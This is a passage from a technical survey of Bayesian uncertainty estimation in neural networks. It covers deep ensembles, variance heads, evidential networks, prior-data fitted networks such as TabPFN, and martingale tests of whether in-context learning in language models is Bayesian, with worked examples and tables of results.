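The theorem also fits real ensembles less well than idealised ones. Suppose two members reach log-likelihoods of −100 and −101. With equal prior probabilities, their posterior probabilities are 73% and 27%. But the theorem's optimal prior gives the second member zero probability, because its likelihood is below the maximum. Trained networks rarely tie exactly, and weight penalties and early stopping both keep them from the maximum, so applying the theorem strictly would mean keeping only the network that fits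 best.

The learned prior also cannot be used for updating. After one reading of 1, it puts all its probability on $\theta = 1$. If the next reading is 0, Bayes' rule leaves that distribution unchanged. Retraining on both readings without a penalty gives 0.5, which requires a different prior.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal in their sense and that the theorem doesn't identify the one with the best uncertainty. They also say that one could call such priors "too strong", since making the prior equal to the posterior trivialises Bayesian inference. They suggest looking for the most diverse of the optimal priors, or restricting the family so that the best prior concentrates near the maximum-likelihood weights instead of exactly on them. They see no conflict with Wild and colleagues, who fixed the prior, and they seem to be right, because the two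 results concern different questions. Only the result with a fixed prior tests whether deep ensembles have the guarantees that come with Bayes' rule.

Experiments by Taiga Abe and others complicate every diversity-based explanation of why deep ensembles work well. A single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble had equally good uncertainty scores. If that holds generally, much of an ensemble's advantage on standard tests comes from its higher accuracy and has little to do with covering the posterior.

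### Adding local uncertainty to each member

If an ensemble covers several basins but ignores the uncertainty inside each one, the obvious improvement is to give every member its own approximate posterior. Wilson and Izmailov proposed doing this with a mixture of normal distributions centred on separate solutions, and reported better results than plain ensembles. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea at larger ensemble sizes.

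They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of network and data. Two combinations used CIFAR-10, and the other three each used one of CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), sentences from film reviews, and properties of molecules. They then added one of three approximations around each trained network. One was SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through when training continues at a constant step size. The other two were a last-layer Laplace approximation and a version of it with a more flexible shape. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 for one network and for ensembles of five and twenty.

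| Added to each member | Log-likelihood, 1 | 5 | 20 | Calibration error, 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.022 | −0.799 | −0.755 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| SWAG | −0.960 | −0.802 | −0.772 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.997 | −0.813 | −0.779 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Flexible Laplace | −0.995 | −0.836 | −0.805 | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.103 |

Every approximation improves a single network, but the plain ensemble has caught up at five members and is clearly ahead at twenty. The pattern was similar across the five combinations. Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods by log-likelihood, including one that averages the weights along the training path without adding uncertainty. Plain training had the worst average rank for single networks, at 4.6, and the best for ensembles of twenty, at 2.2. On the molecules, however, ensembles of twenty with SWAG or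 the flexible Laplace approximation still beat plain ones, and ensembles of dropout networks did best on both the molecules and the film reviews. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that stronger regularisation explains the dropout results.

Arithmetic explains part of the reversal. An ensemble's average confidence can't exceed that of its members, because averaging distributions never raises the highest probability above the average of their highest probabilities. The networks with the flexible Laplace approximation were 73.5% accurate and nearly calibrated, with an average confidence of at most about 75%. An ensemble of twenty was 79.1% accurate, so it had to be underconfident by at least four points. Plain networks are overconfident, and averaging partly corrects that.

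Further tests support this explanation. More posterior samples didn't help the Bayesian ensembles, but shrinking the spread around each member improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case they tried. When they also tuned the members' weights on a validation set, allowing them to be unequal, the best weights were almost equal. This supports equal voting as a way to predict, but it is little evidence about whether the basins contain equal posterior probability, since the weights were chosen for predictive performance.

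The comparison shows that applying a recognised Bayesian approximation to every member doesn't reliably improve an ensemble's predictions. This doesn't imply that exact Bayesian inference is worse than an ensemble, since the sampled posterior beat deep ensembles on ordinary test images in the 2021 reference run. The approximations tested are crude, two of the three cover only the last layer, and Jordahn and colleagues tuned each member separately instead of tuning the ensemble as a whole. They also mention poor priors on weights as a possible cause of the result.

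Large ensembles with local uncertainty were still slightly better than plain ones at separating unfamiliar data from familiar data, but they lost some performance on the familiar data as a result, and the best approximation varied between data sets. An engineer who chose between the two kinds of ensemble by log-likelihood on held-out examples would usually pick the plain one. That is reasonable for sorting photographs, but less obviously so for an ensemble of reward models, whose members have to disagree about responses that nobody has labelled.

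## Variance heads and evidential networks

Each member of a deep ensemble can predict a variance as well as a mean, using an extra output called a variance head. Some systems, including some reward models, use a single network with a variance head instead of an ensemble, but the predicted variance may not measure what the network doesn't know. Evidential networks output a distribution over possible predictions in a single pass. Both methods avoid training and running many networks. The training loss determines whether their outputs resemble anything in a posterior.

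### What a variance head learns

The network has two outputs for each input, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. For one example it is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

The first term penalizes a large variance everywhere, and the second penalizes a small variance where the errors are large. Training needs no labels for the variance. If several examples share an input, the best value for $\sigma^2$ there is their average squared error.

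In the running example, suppose the readings now scatter around the true value with variance 1. (If every reading were 1, as before, the best variance would be zero.) Training sets the mean output to the average reading. The variance output then averages $(n-1)/n$ over repeated experiments, while the posterior variance of $\theta$ under the prior $N(0,1)$ is $1/(n+1)$.

| Readings | Posterior variance of $\theta$ | Average output of the variance head |
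|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The variance head estimates only the noise part of the predictive variance, leaving out the posterior variance. After one reading, when almost nothing is known about $\theta$, the fitted mean passes exactly through the reading and the variance output is zero. As data accumulate, the variance output tends to 1, the variance of the noise, while the posterior variance tends to 0.

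Osband and colleagues use the coin from earlier to make the same point about "distributional" reinforcement learning, which learns the distribution of an agent's rewards instead of just their average. As equal numbers of heads and tails accumulate, beliefs about the bias concentrate around 0.5, but the distribution of outcomes still has half its mass on 0 and half on 1. An agent that explored because outcomes were spread out would keep tossing the coin even after it knew the bias almost exactly.

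Class probabilities have the same limitation. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) classifies all of a learner's uncertainty as aleatoric if the learner commits to one hypothesis.

The loss contains terms only for the training inputs, so it does not constrain the variance far from them. The predicted variance there depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose the log-variance is linear in $x$, as it eventually is in any direction for a network of $\max(0,z)$ units that outputs the log-variance. If the variance rises from 1 at $x=0$ to 2 at $x=1$, the prediction at $x=10$ is 1,024, whereas if it falls from 1 to 0.5, the prediction is about 0.001. Neither value reflects the lack of data there. Kendall and Gal (2017) warn in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify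 inputs unlike the training data.

### When the mean fits badly

A network with a variance head can also fit its training data poorly. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks on a sine wave with amplitude 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. With the Gaussian loss, the network still hadn't fitted the wave after ten million updates, while with squared error it took about 100,000. Changing the optimiser or the architecture didn't remove the problem.

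The gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean explains this:

$$\frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

If the predicted variance equals the squared error at each point, a point with an error of 0.1 has a gradient of size 10, while a point with an error of 1 has a gradient of size 1. The point that the network already fits well therefore has ten times as much influence on training. Under squared-error loss, the gradient sizes would be 0.1 and 1. When the network is slow to fit a region, it predicts a high variance there, which reduces the region's influence on training and keeps the fit poor. In the sine experiment, points in the badly fitted region ended up with about a hundredth of their normal influence.

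The same weighting is useful when the errors really come from noise, and Kendall and Gal had presented it as an advantage because it reduces the influence of wrong labels. But when Seitzer and colleagues trained a network to predict how a simulated object would move, the network treated hard examples as noisy and effectively ignored them. Those examples were the most important ones to get right because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

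Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, which the software treats as a constant when it computes gradients. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend starting with 0.5. On a simulated robot arm that picks up objects, this value reduced the typical prediction error from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and raised the log-likelihood from 18.7 to 24.7. It also improved accuracy on most of twelve standard regression data sets, though the average error nearly doubled on a small data set about yachts. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, often gave better likelihoods but less accurate means. All of these changes help the head estimate noise, but not epistemic uncertainty.

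### Adding a distribution over weights

Kendall and Gal get both kinds of uncertainty by combining a variance head with Monte Carlo dropout. Each of $T$ dropout passes gives a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the estimated total variance is

$$\frac1T\sum_t \mu_t^2 - \Big(\frac1T\sum_t \mu_t\Big)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t \sigma_t^2.$$

This is the law of total variance again. If three passes give means of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and variances of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance of the means contributes 0.027 to the total and the average variance contributes 1.

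Only the part of the predictive variance that comes from the distribution over weights could be Bayesian. The variance head belongs to the likelihood, where it replaces a fixed noise level with one that depends on the input. Training a single network with this loss and a penalty on large weights gives a MAP estimate, and Kendall and Gal say that this doesn't capture epistemic uncertainty. The spread of the means across sampled weights estimates posterior uncertainty if those samples approximate the posterior. Samples from dropout masks often approximate it badly, for the reasons already given. An engineer could replace the masks with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and keep the same formula.

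A good variance head indirectly improves the posterior. In the earlier example, the model assumed a noise variance of 1 when the real variance was 9, and its 95% intervals covered the truth only about half the time. A head that learned the value 9 would give the posterior the right width.

In their experiments on road scenes and indoor depth, Kendall and Gal found the variance head more useful than the distribution over weights, because large data sets leave little epistemic uncertainty about familiar images. But in one case where the network mislabeled a footpath, the epistemic estimate was high and the head's aleatoric estimate was not.

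### Evidential networks

An evidential network has no distribution over weights. Instead, it outputs the parameters of a distribution over its own predictions. For classification this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of class probabilities. With $K$ classes, the network outputs a non-negative number $e_k(x)$ for each, called the evidence, and sets

$$\alpha_k = 1 + e_k(x), \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k.$$

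The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$, and a larger $S$ means a narrower distribution around that prediction. With two classes, $\alpha = (1.1, 1.1)$ and $\alpha = (11, 11)$ both predict one half, but the standard deviations around it are 0.28 and 0.10.

The notation comes from exact Bayesian inference. If a coin's bias has a flat prior, the posterior after ten heads and ten tails is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $(11, 11)$, written $\mathrm{Dir}(11,11)$. The evidence there is a count of tosses. In an evidential network, it is the output of a trained function, and whether it behaves like a count depends on the loss. A common choice is

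$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))}\big[-\log \pi_y\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big),$$

averaged over the training examples. The first term is the expected loss of a list of class probabilities $\pi$ drawn from the predicted distribution. The second, the regulariser, penalises departures from the flat distribution. The method that gave the approach its name, from 2018, uses squared error in the first term. Some other versions also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, for which the target is the flat distribution.

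### Why labels do not reward honest uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that a loss of this type does not reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Ordinary losses work for class probabilities because the labels are draws from the true probabilities, so the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss. This doesn't work for a distribution over probabilities because the data contain no draws from that distribution. A coin, for example, has only one bias, so its flips don't provide a sample of different biases from which to learn their distribution.

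For a fair coin, if we look only at the first term, a distribution with all its mass on a bias of 0.5 has an expected loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per toss. The flat distribution makes the same prediction but has an expected loss of 1, because the loss is convex, so its average over many biases is higher than the loss at their average. $\mathrm{Dir}(11,11)$ has an expected loss of 0.72. The narrowest distribution therefore always has the lowest expected loss, however many tosses the network was trained on. Bengs and colleagues prove this for every convex loss.

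The regulariser prevents the collapse, but what it adds isn't the missing uncertainty either. If a fraction $f$ of the tosses are heads, the distribution that minimises the full loss is

$$\mathrm{Dir}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{\lambda},\; 1+\frac{1-f}{\lambda}\right).$$

The number of tosses doesn't appear in it. The result is what Bayes' rule would give after $1/\lambda$ tosses, however many there really were.

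| Tosses, half of them heads | Exact posterior, standard deviation | Evidential, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Evidential, $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.139 | 0.016 |

Bayesian inference, including the generalised version of Bissiri and colleagues, sums the losses over all examples and adds a single penalty for moving away from the prior. The evidential loss instead adds this penalty for every example, so the total penalty grows as fast as the number of examples.

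Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ would correct the coin example exactly. Bengs and colleagues consider decreasing $\lambda$ as the sample size grows, but object that the engineer rather than the learner would then control the uncertainty. Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ is also a problem in a network, because the evidence at an input should depend on how many training examples resemble it, and the target would instead be a whole data set's worth of evidence at every training input, common or rare.

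Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in two of the original argument's three theorems. One theorem said that a small enough positive $\lambda$ still leads to complete certainty. This no longer holds after the correction, as the last column of the table illustrates. The other said that uncertainty fails to vanish with infinite data when $\lambda$ is too large, but Shen and colleagues prove that this happens for every positive $\lambda$.

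The simulations by Bengs and colleagues also support the case against evidential networks less than they appear to. For a fair coin and $\lambda = 1$, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000 (a flat distribution has about 10 bits), so the distribution narrowed substantially with more data. These figures closely match those for a penalty applied once to the whole data set, which is generalised Bayesian updating, rather than those for the per-example loss above. The case against evidential networks therefore rests on the formula and on later experiments.

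### Tests on data

The formula holds for a flexible enough network that minimizes its loss on unlimited data. To see what happens in practice, Shen and colleagues trained several evidential methods on image sets of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with $\lambda$, although the randomness of the labels doesn't depend on a training setting. The coin example shows how this happens. With $\lambda = 1$ and unlimited tosses, the fitted distribution is $\mathrm{Dir}(1.5, 1.5)$, and the entropy formula assigns 0.80 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and 0.20 to epistemic uncertainty, instead of the correct 1 and 0.

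These networks can still be good at detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as Shen and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001. A small $\lambda$ sets a very large target for the total evidence at every training input, up to 10,000 here, so an input with much less evidence stands out. They point out that an existing type of detector, which isn't presented as a measure of uncertainty, is trained in a similar way, with target levels for its score chosen by hand. But an evidential network trained only on familiar data has no target for unfamiliar inputs, so its evidence for them can take any value, as a variance head's output can. One version is designed to prevent this by calculating the evidence from the density of training examples near the input. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it had no clear advantage, and its density models performed poorly even with a moderate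 number of dimensions.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential networks with a reference measure of uncertainty, which was how much predictions varied across 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a different training set from the same source. The task was to estimate a probability that changes smoothly with one input, with training data on only half of the input range. Without a regulariser, the evidential bands were almost as thin as a line. With a regulariser, they were wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were no data. No value of $\lambda$ they tried between 0 and 0.5 brought the bands close to the reference, with either 100 or 1,000 training examples.

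This reference differs from a Bayesian posterior. In the running example, the average reading has variance $1/n$ across data sets, while the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$. After one reading these are 1 and 0.5, so exact inference would fail the test. After 99 readings they are 0.0101 and 0.01, so a large mismatch near plentiful data counts against an evidential network by either standard. Where data are missing, the posterior depends on the prior, and the comparison is less informative.

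Jürgens and colleagues' result about regression doesn't depend on any reference. Evidential networks for regression usually output four numbers that describe a joint distribution over the mean and the noise variance, but in many versions the loss scores only the resulting predictive distribution. Different settings of the four numbers can give exactly the same predictive distribution. For instance, one setting splits a total variance of 2 into 1 for noise and 1 for uncertainty about the mean, and another splits it into 1.8 and 0.2. Both have the same loss on any data, so only the regulariser or the random start can determine which one a network learns. In a classification experiment with a loss of this kind, Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples and got widely varying parameters. A regulariser made the runs agree better, but that doesn't make the split correct.

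### How defenders reply

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the method as generalised Bayesian inference. In their account, the flat Dirichlet is the prior, the evidence is a set of pseudo-counts, and $1/\lambda$ is the weight on the likelihood. They accept that the network's weights are a single estimate and that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with infinite data. They say the network measures a third quantity, distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities at one input given the weights.

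The derivation is sound only for a single label, because it updates a fresh flat prior on each example separately. Suppose a training set contains a hundred indistinguishable images, half labelled "cat" and half "dog". Bayes' rule would combine the labels into $\mathrm{Dir}(51,51)$. The evidential objective treats each label as a separate problem, so its optimum is the same as it would be for two images, one with each label. The variant that Liu and colleagues propose also lets the strength of the prior depend on the evidence and changes the likelihood's weight during training, so neither the prior nor the likelihood counts as fixed in advance by the standards discussed earlier.

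With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, their variant scored 92.6 at detection, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method, though its score varied by about 6 points between runs. As images became more corrupted, its uncertainty followed a different trend from the disagreement in an ensemble. They take this as evidence that distributional and epistemic uncertainty are different things, and if they are right, an evidential network can't replace an ensemble.

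Evidential learning can be defended more modestly, without claiming that it is Bayesian. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses it to model clicks on search results, accepts that the optimum has the wrong shape and treats the output as a useful heuristic. It argues that entropy regularisation and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing. That is plausible, but the distribution's width then depends partly on when training stopped. In experiments by Jürgens and colleagues, the parameters of unregularised networks were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. They think evidential scores can rank inputs by familiarity even if the size of the scores has no meaning, which would explain the good detection results.

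Shen and colleagues supply the missing target by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of those networks' predictions. The evidential network's epistemic uncertainty did fall as the data grew, and it was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and its own mistakes. It still needs only one pass per prediction, but all the other networks have to be trained first. How Bayesian the result is depends on the networks it copies.

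### Problems with the two-way split

All these methods assume that a network can divide its uncertainty into noise and ignorance, and researchers have begun to question that division. One difficulty is that what counts as noise depends on the network's inputs. Suppose a hidden switch sets the target to 1 or −1 with equal probability. A variance head learns a variance of 1, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. If the engineer adds the switch's position to the inputs, the variance falls to 0.

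A model that is too simple causes a similar confusion. If the fitted mean is wrong by 2 everywhere and the noise variance is 1, the head learns a variance of $2^2 + 1 = 5$. Shaker and Hüllermeier count uncertainty about the right type of model as epistemic, but the head puts the whole error into the aleatoric part. Using a posterior over the same simple model would lead to the same mistake.

Bengs and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty has no true value to check an estimate against, because it depends on the learner's assumptions as well as the data. A learner that allows curves is less certain about the next prediction than one that allows only straight lines, and both can follow Bayes' rule exactly. An evidential score therefore can't be right or wrong until somebody states the prior and the model.

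The division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the measure. Suppose half the sampled networks predict a noise variance of 0.5, half predict 1.5, and all predict the same mean. The epistemic part is zero in Kendall and Gal's formula, which counts only differences between the predicted means. The mutual information between the outcome and the weights is positive, because the networks predict different distributions. Jürgens and colleagues also cite doubts about whether total uncertainty is the sum of the two parts.

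The distinction between noise and model uncertainty is still useful. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* used it to choose which examples to label when some regions are much noisier than others. A learner that went by total variance would keep requesting labels in the noisy regions, where extra labels improve it little. But a large value from a variance head could mean that the network needs more inputs or more flexibility, or it could reflect irreducible noise. Repeated measurements at the same input would help to distinguish these cases, but most data sets have only one label per input.

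## Networks trained to output Bayesian predictions

A single data set comes from a single true process, so it provides an evidential network with no examples of how else that process might have behaved. To provide such examples, a computer can draw thousands of processes from a prior, simulate data from each, and train one network to predict across all of them. This network has no distribution over its weights, but under the right conditions its output is the posterior predictive distribution.

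### Training on simulated tasks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced these prior-data fitted networks in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a task from the prior. A task might be the slope of a line, or all the weights of a small neural network.
2. Draw a data set from the task and hold out one case.
3. Give the network the rest of the data set and the held-out input. It outputs a distribution for the held-out answer.
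4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the negative log-probability of the actual answer.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The network takes a whole real data set and a new input, and returns a prediction in one pass. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, but without the usual information about position, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction. The method requires only the ability to simulate from the prior, whereas variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo need formulas for the prior and the likelihood.

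The proof that this works is short. Write $q(y \mid x, D)$ for the network's prediction. Among simulated tasks with data set $D$ and new input $x$, the held-out answers have the distribution $p(y \mid x, D)$, so the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x, D)}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = H[p(y \mid x, D)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(y \mid x, D)\big).$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. So the loss averaged over all simulated data sets is lowest when $q = p$ wherever the prior puts probability. The distribution $p(y \mid x, D)$ is the posterior predictive because the simulator draws tasks from the prior and data from the likelihood.

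In the running example, each task draws $\theta$ from $N(0,1)$ and then two readings, each equal to $\theta$ plus noise of variance 1. The network receives the first reading, $y_1$, and predicts the second. Each reading has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so given the first reading, the second has mean $y_1/2$ and variance $2 - \tfrac12 = 1.5$. After a reading of 1, the best possible output is therefore $N(0.5, 1.5)$, as Bayes' rule requires. The network never receives $\theta$, and nobody computes a posterior. The variance is 0.5 larger than the noise variance because $\theta$ varies among simulated tasks with a first reading of 1.

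| Prediction after a first reading $y_1$ | Expected loss above the minimum (nats) |
|---|---|
| $N(y_1/2,\ 1.5)$, the posterior predictive | 0 |
| $N(y_1/2,\ 1)$, plugging in the MAP estimate | 0.047 |
| $N(0,\ 2)$, ignoring the reading | 0.144 |
| $N(y_1,\ 1)$, plugging in the maximum likelihood estimate | 0.297 |

Müller and colleagues prove that the network's output is exact if the network can represent the posterior predictive and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. The loss also weights each error by how often the simulator produces that input. A first reading beyond ±6 occurs in about one task in 45,000, so an error of one nat on all such readings would raise the average loss by only 0.00002. Training therefore does little to correct predictions for inputs that are rare under the prior.

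The exact target can also differ from what a user expects. If the prior links the inputs to how outcomes depend on them, the new input is evidence about the task. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, calls this unintuitive and notes that the first prior-data fitted networks used priors without such a link.

### How close trained networks come

For a Gaussian process with known hyperparameters, the exact Bayesian predictions can be computed and compared with the network's. Müller and colleagues found that the network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the hyperparameters were also uncertain, the exact predictions had no closed form, so they compared the network with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The network scored better on data from the prior and was at least 1,000 times as fast.

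A sampler that predicts worse than the network can't serve as a reference for it. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) therefore built a stronger one for *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They generated realistic tables of inputs, labelled them with random neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, and ran 24 sampling chains per task. The sampler predicted slightly better than the prior-fitted network, mostly because of a small share of inputs. The gap was widest for data-set sizes that were rare in training.

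More training doesn't close the gap completely. Hülskamp and colleagues trained copies of one small network from different random starts on separate simulated data, then compared their predictions on real tables. After about 10,000 simulated data sets, two copies chose different classes in 9.1% of cases, and further data reduced this only to 7.6%. Averaging several copies' predictions improved the log-likelihood at every network size they tried. So a deep ensemble is useful here too, because training leaves some doubt about which function the network should have learned. As with any ensemble, errors that all the copies share don't show up as disagreement.

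### Outside the training prior

Hülskamp and colleagues distinguish approximation error from the error caused by a prior that doesn't match real tasks. Better training reduces only the approximation error. Even a perfect network trained on tasks from $N(0,1)$ is as overconfident as exact inference when the true $\theta$ is 3. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which estimates of causal effects become biased when the simulated tasks differ from the real process.

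A second problem arises when the real data set is larger than any in training. TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables, was originally trained on data sets of up to about 1,000 rows but kept improving when given more. Nagler argues that this isn't Bayesian learning, because nothing makes the network behave like a posterior predictive at sizes it has never seen. It improves instead because a transformer combines examples with weights that add up to one, so each example has less influence as the data set grows. This reduces the variance of the predictions across data sets but doesn't necessarily reduce their bias.

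For instance, suppose a network averages its readings and has trained only on tasks with one reading. It learns to predict a normal distribution with half the average as its mean and a variance of 1.5. Given ninety-nine readings of 1, it still predicts $N(0.5, 1.5)$, but the correct prediction is $N(0.99, 1.01)$. With so many readings, the output hardly varies between data sets, but it stays close to the wrong value.

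Nagler tested TabPFN on 500 simulated data sets with five inputs, where the probability of a class followed a sine wave. The variance of the predictions fell in proportion to $1/n$ throughout, where $n$ is the number of rows. The bias fell until about 1,000 rows, the largest data set size used in TabPFN's training, and then levelled off. When TabPFN received only the rows nearest to each new input, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

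Later versions accept far more data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on its own model, describes a network released in September that takes up to a million rows. The network came first among 52 methods on a benchmark that scores whole predictive distributions, and it beat the best conventional method there in 91% of comparisons. It is weaker on tables where new cases differ systematically from the training rows because they come from a later period or an unseen group, such as another hospital. Tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still scored higher overall on these tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on those with up to 100,000 rows.

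These rankings measure accuracy, not closeness to the posterior, which nobody can compute for a prior this complicated. The prior exists only as a simulator, but the developers fix it before seeing a user's data, so it meets the main condition for a Bayesian derivation. Prior Labs tuned the simulator towards kinds of tables that earlier models handled badly. This is a mild form of learning the prior from data, because a new user's table doesn't influence the prior.

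### Language models as implicit Bayesian learners

A language model can also learn from a data set in its input. Given several labelled examples in the prompt, it often predicts the next case well, although its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have proposed that it is Bayesian inference.

The log-loss proof makes it plausible that language models learn to make Bayesian predictions. They are trained to predict the next piece of text, and texts differ in topic, author and format. If we treat these properties as hidden and drawn from a prior, the best predictor infers them from the text so far and averages over what remains uncertain. In 2021, Xie and others proved a version of this for an ideal model trained on artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on an unobserved state.

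*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that this theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. It also cites recent experiments in which small transformers approximated exact posterior predictions on controlled tasks. For a commercial language model, nobody wrote down a prior or a likelihood, so there is no known posterior predictive distribution to compare its predictions with. A test therefore has to check for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have.

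### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised such a test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* It uses the fact, discussed at the start in connection with updating, that Bayesian beliefs have no foreseeable drift. Suppose a model has seen $n$ observations, generates more from its own predictions, and adds them to the prompt. The martingale property requires that its later predictions equal its present one on average:

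$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_{n+k} = y \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n+k-1}) \,\big|\, y_1, \dots, y_n\big] = p(y_{n+1} = y \mid y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The data must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as with coin tosses. A Bayesian model of such data treats the observations as independent draws from the same distribution once $\theta$ is known. Every future observation then has the same predictive distribution, the average of $p(y \mid \theta)$ over the current posterior, and both sides of the equation equal this average.

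In the running example, the prediction after a reading of 1 is $N(0.5, 1.5)$. If the model generates a reading $y$ and adds it to the data, the next prediction is $N\!\left(\tfrac{1+y}{3}, \tfrac43\right)$. Averaged over $y$, this again has mean 0.5 and variance $\tfrac43 + \tfrac{1.5}{9} = 1.5$. If a model violates the property, adding data it generated changes its predictions on average. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that uses a language model halfway through a trial to simulate the remaining patients and help decide whether to stop early. Averaged over simulations, the expected result of the trial shouldn't change.

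They gave each model a series of observations, told it that these were independent draws from one distribution, and had it generate more. In the experiments with numbers, they collected 200 continuations per setting. One statistic was the average of the first half of the generated values minus the average of the second half, which they compared with the range that an explicit Bayesian model produces.

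| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range, GPT-4 often outside |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Coin tosses | 100 | 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral drift steadily towards one side |
| Normal readings, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients with symptom and diagnosis | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

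GPT-3.5 passed the test on normally distributed readings but failed a simpler check. Its generated values had a variance of 0.71, but the variance should have been at least 1, because the prompt gave the noise variance as 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that. Falck and colleagues also found that, as the number of observed coin tosses grew, epistemic uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian model.

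They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The evidence against exact Bayesian inference is strong for these models, which are now several generations old. But a test with hundreds of continuations can detect small deviations, and the result doesn't show how much those deviations matter.

### How much the violations matter

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure how far language models' predictions depart from Bayesian ones in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that the predictions change with the order of the examples, which rules out exact Bayesian inference, and calculate how much higher a model's log loss is than a Bayesian predictor's. With 256 coin tosses in the prompt, the difference was 0.020 bits per prediction for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion (after mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution).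 The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially after few examples.

This is a good defence of the model's next prediction but a weaker one of its epistemic uncertainty. After 256 tosses, the next hundred carry only about 0.24 bits of information about the coin's bias. If an error of 0.020 bits per toss persisted over those hundred tosses, the error in the joint prediction would be 2 bits, about eight times the information that separates a coin of uncertain bias from one of known bias. A model can therefore predict each toss well while its predictions over many tosses reveal little about its remaining uncertainty about the bias.

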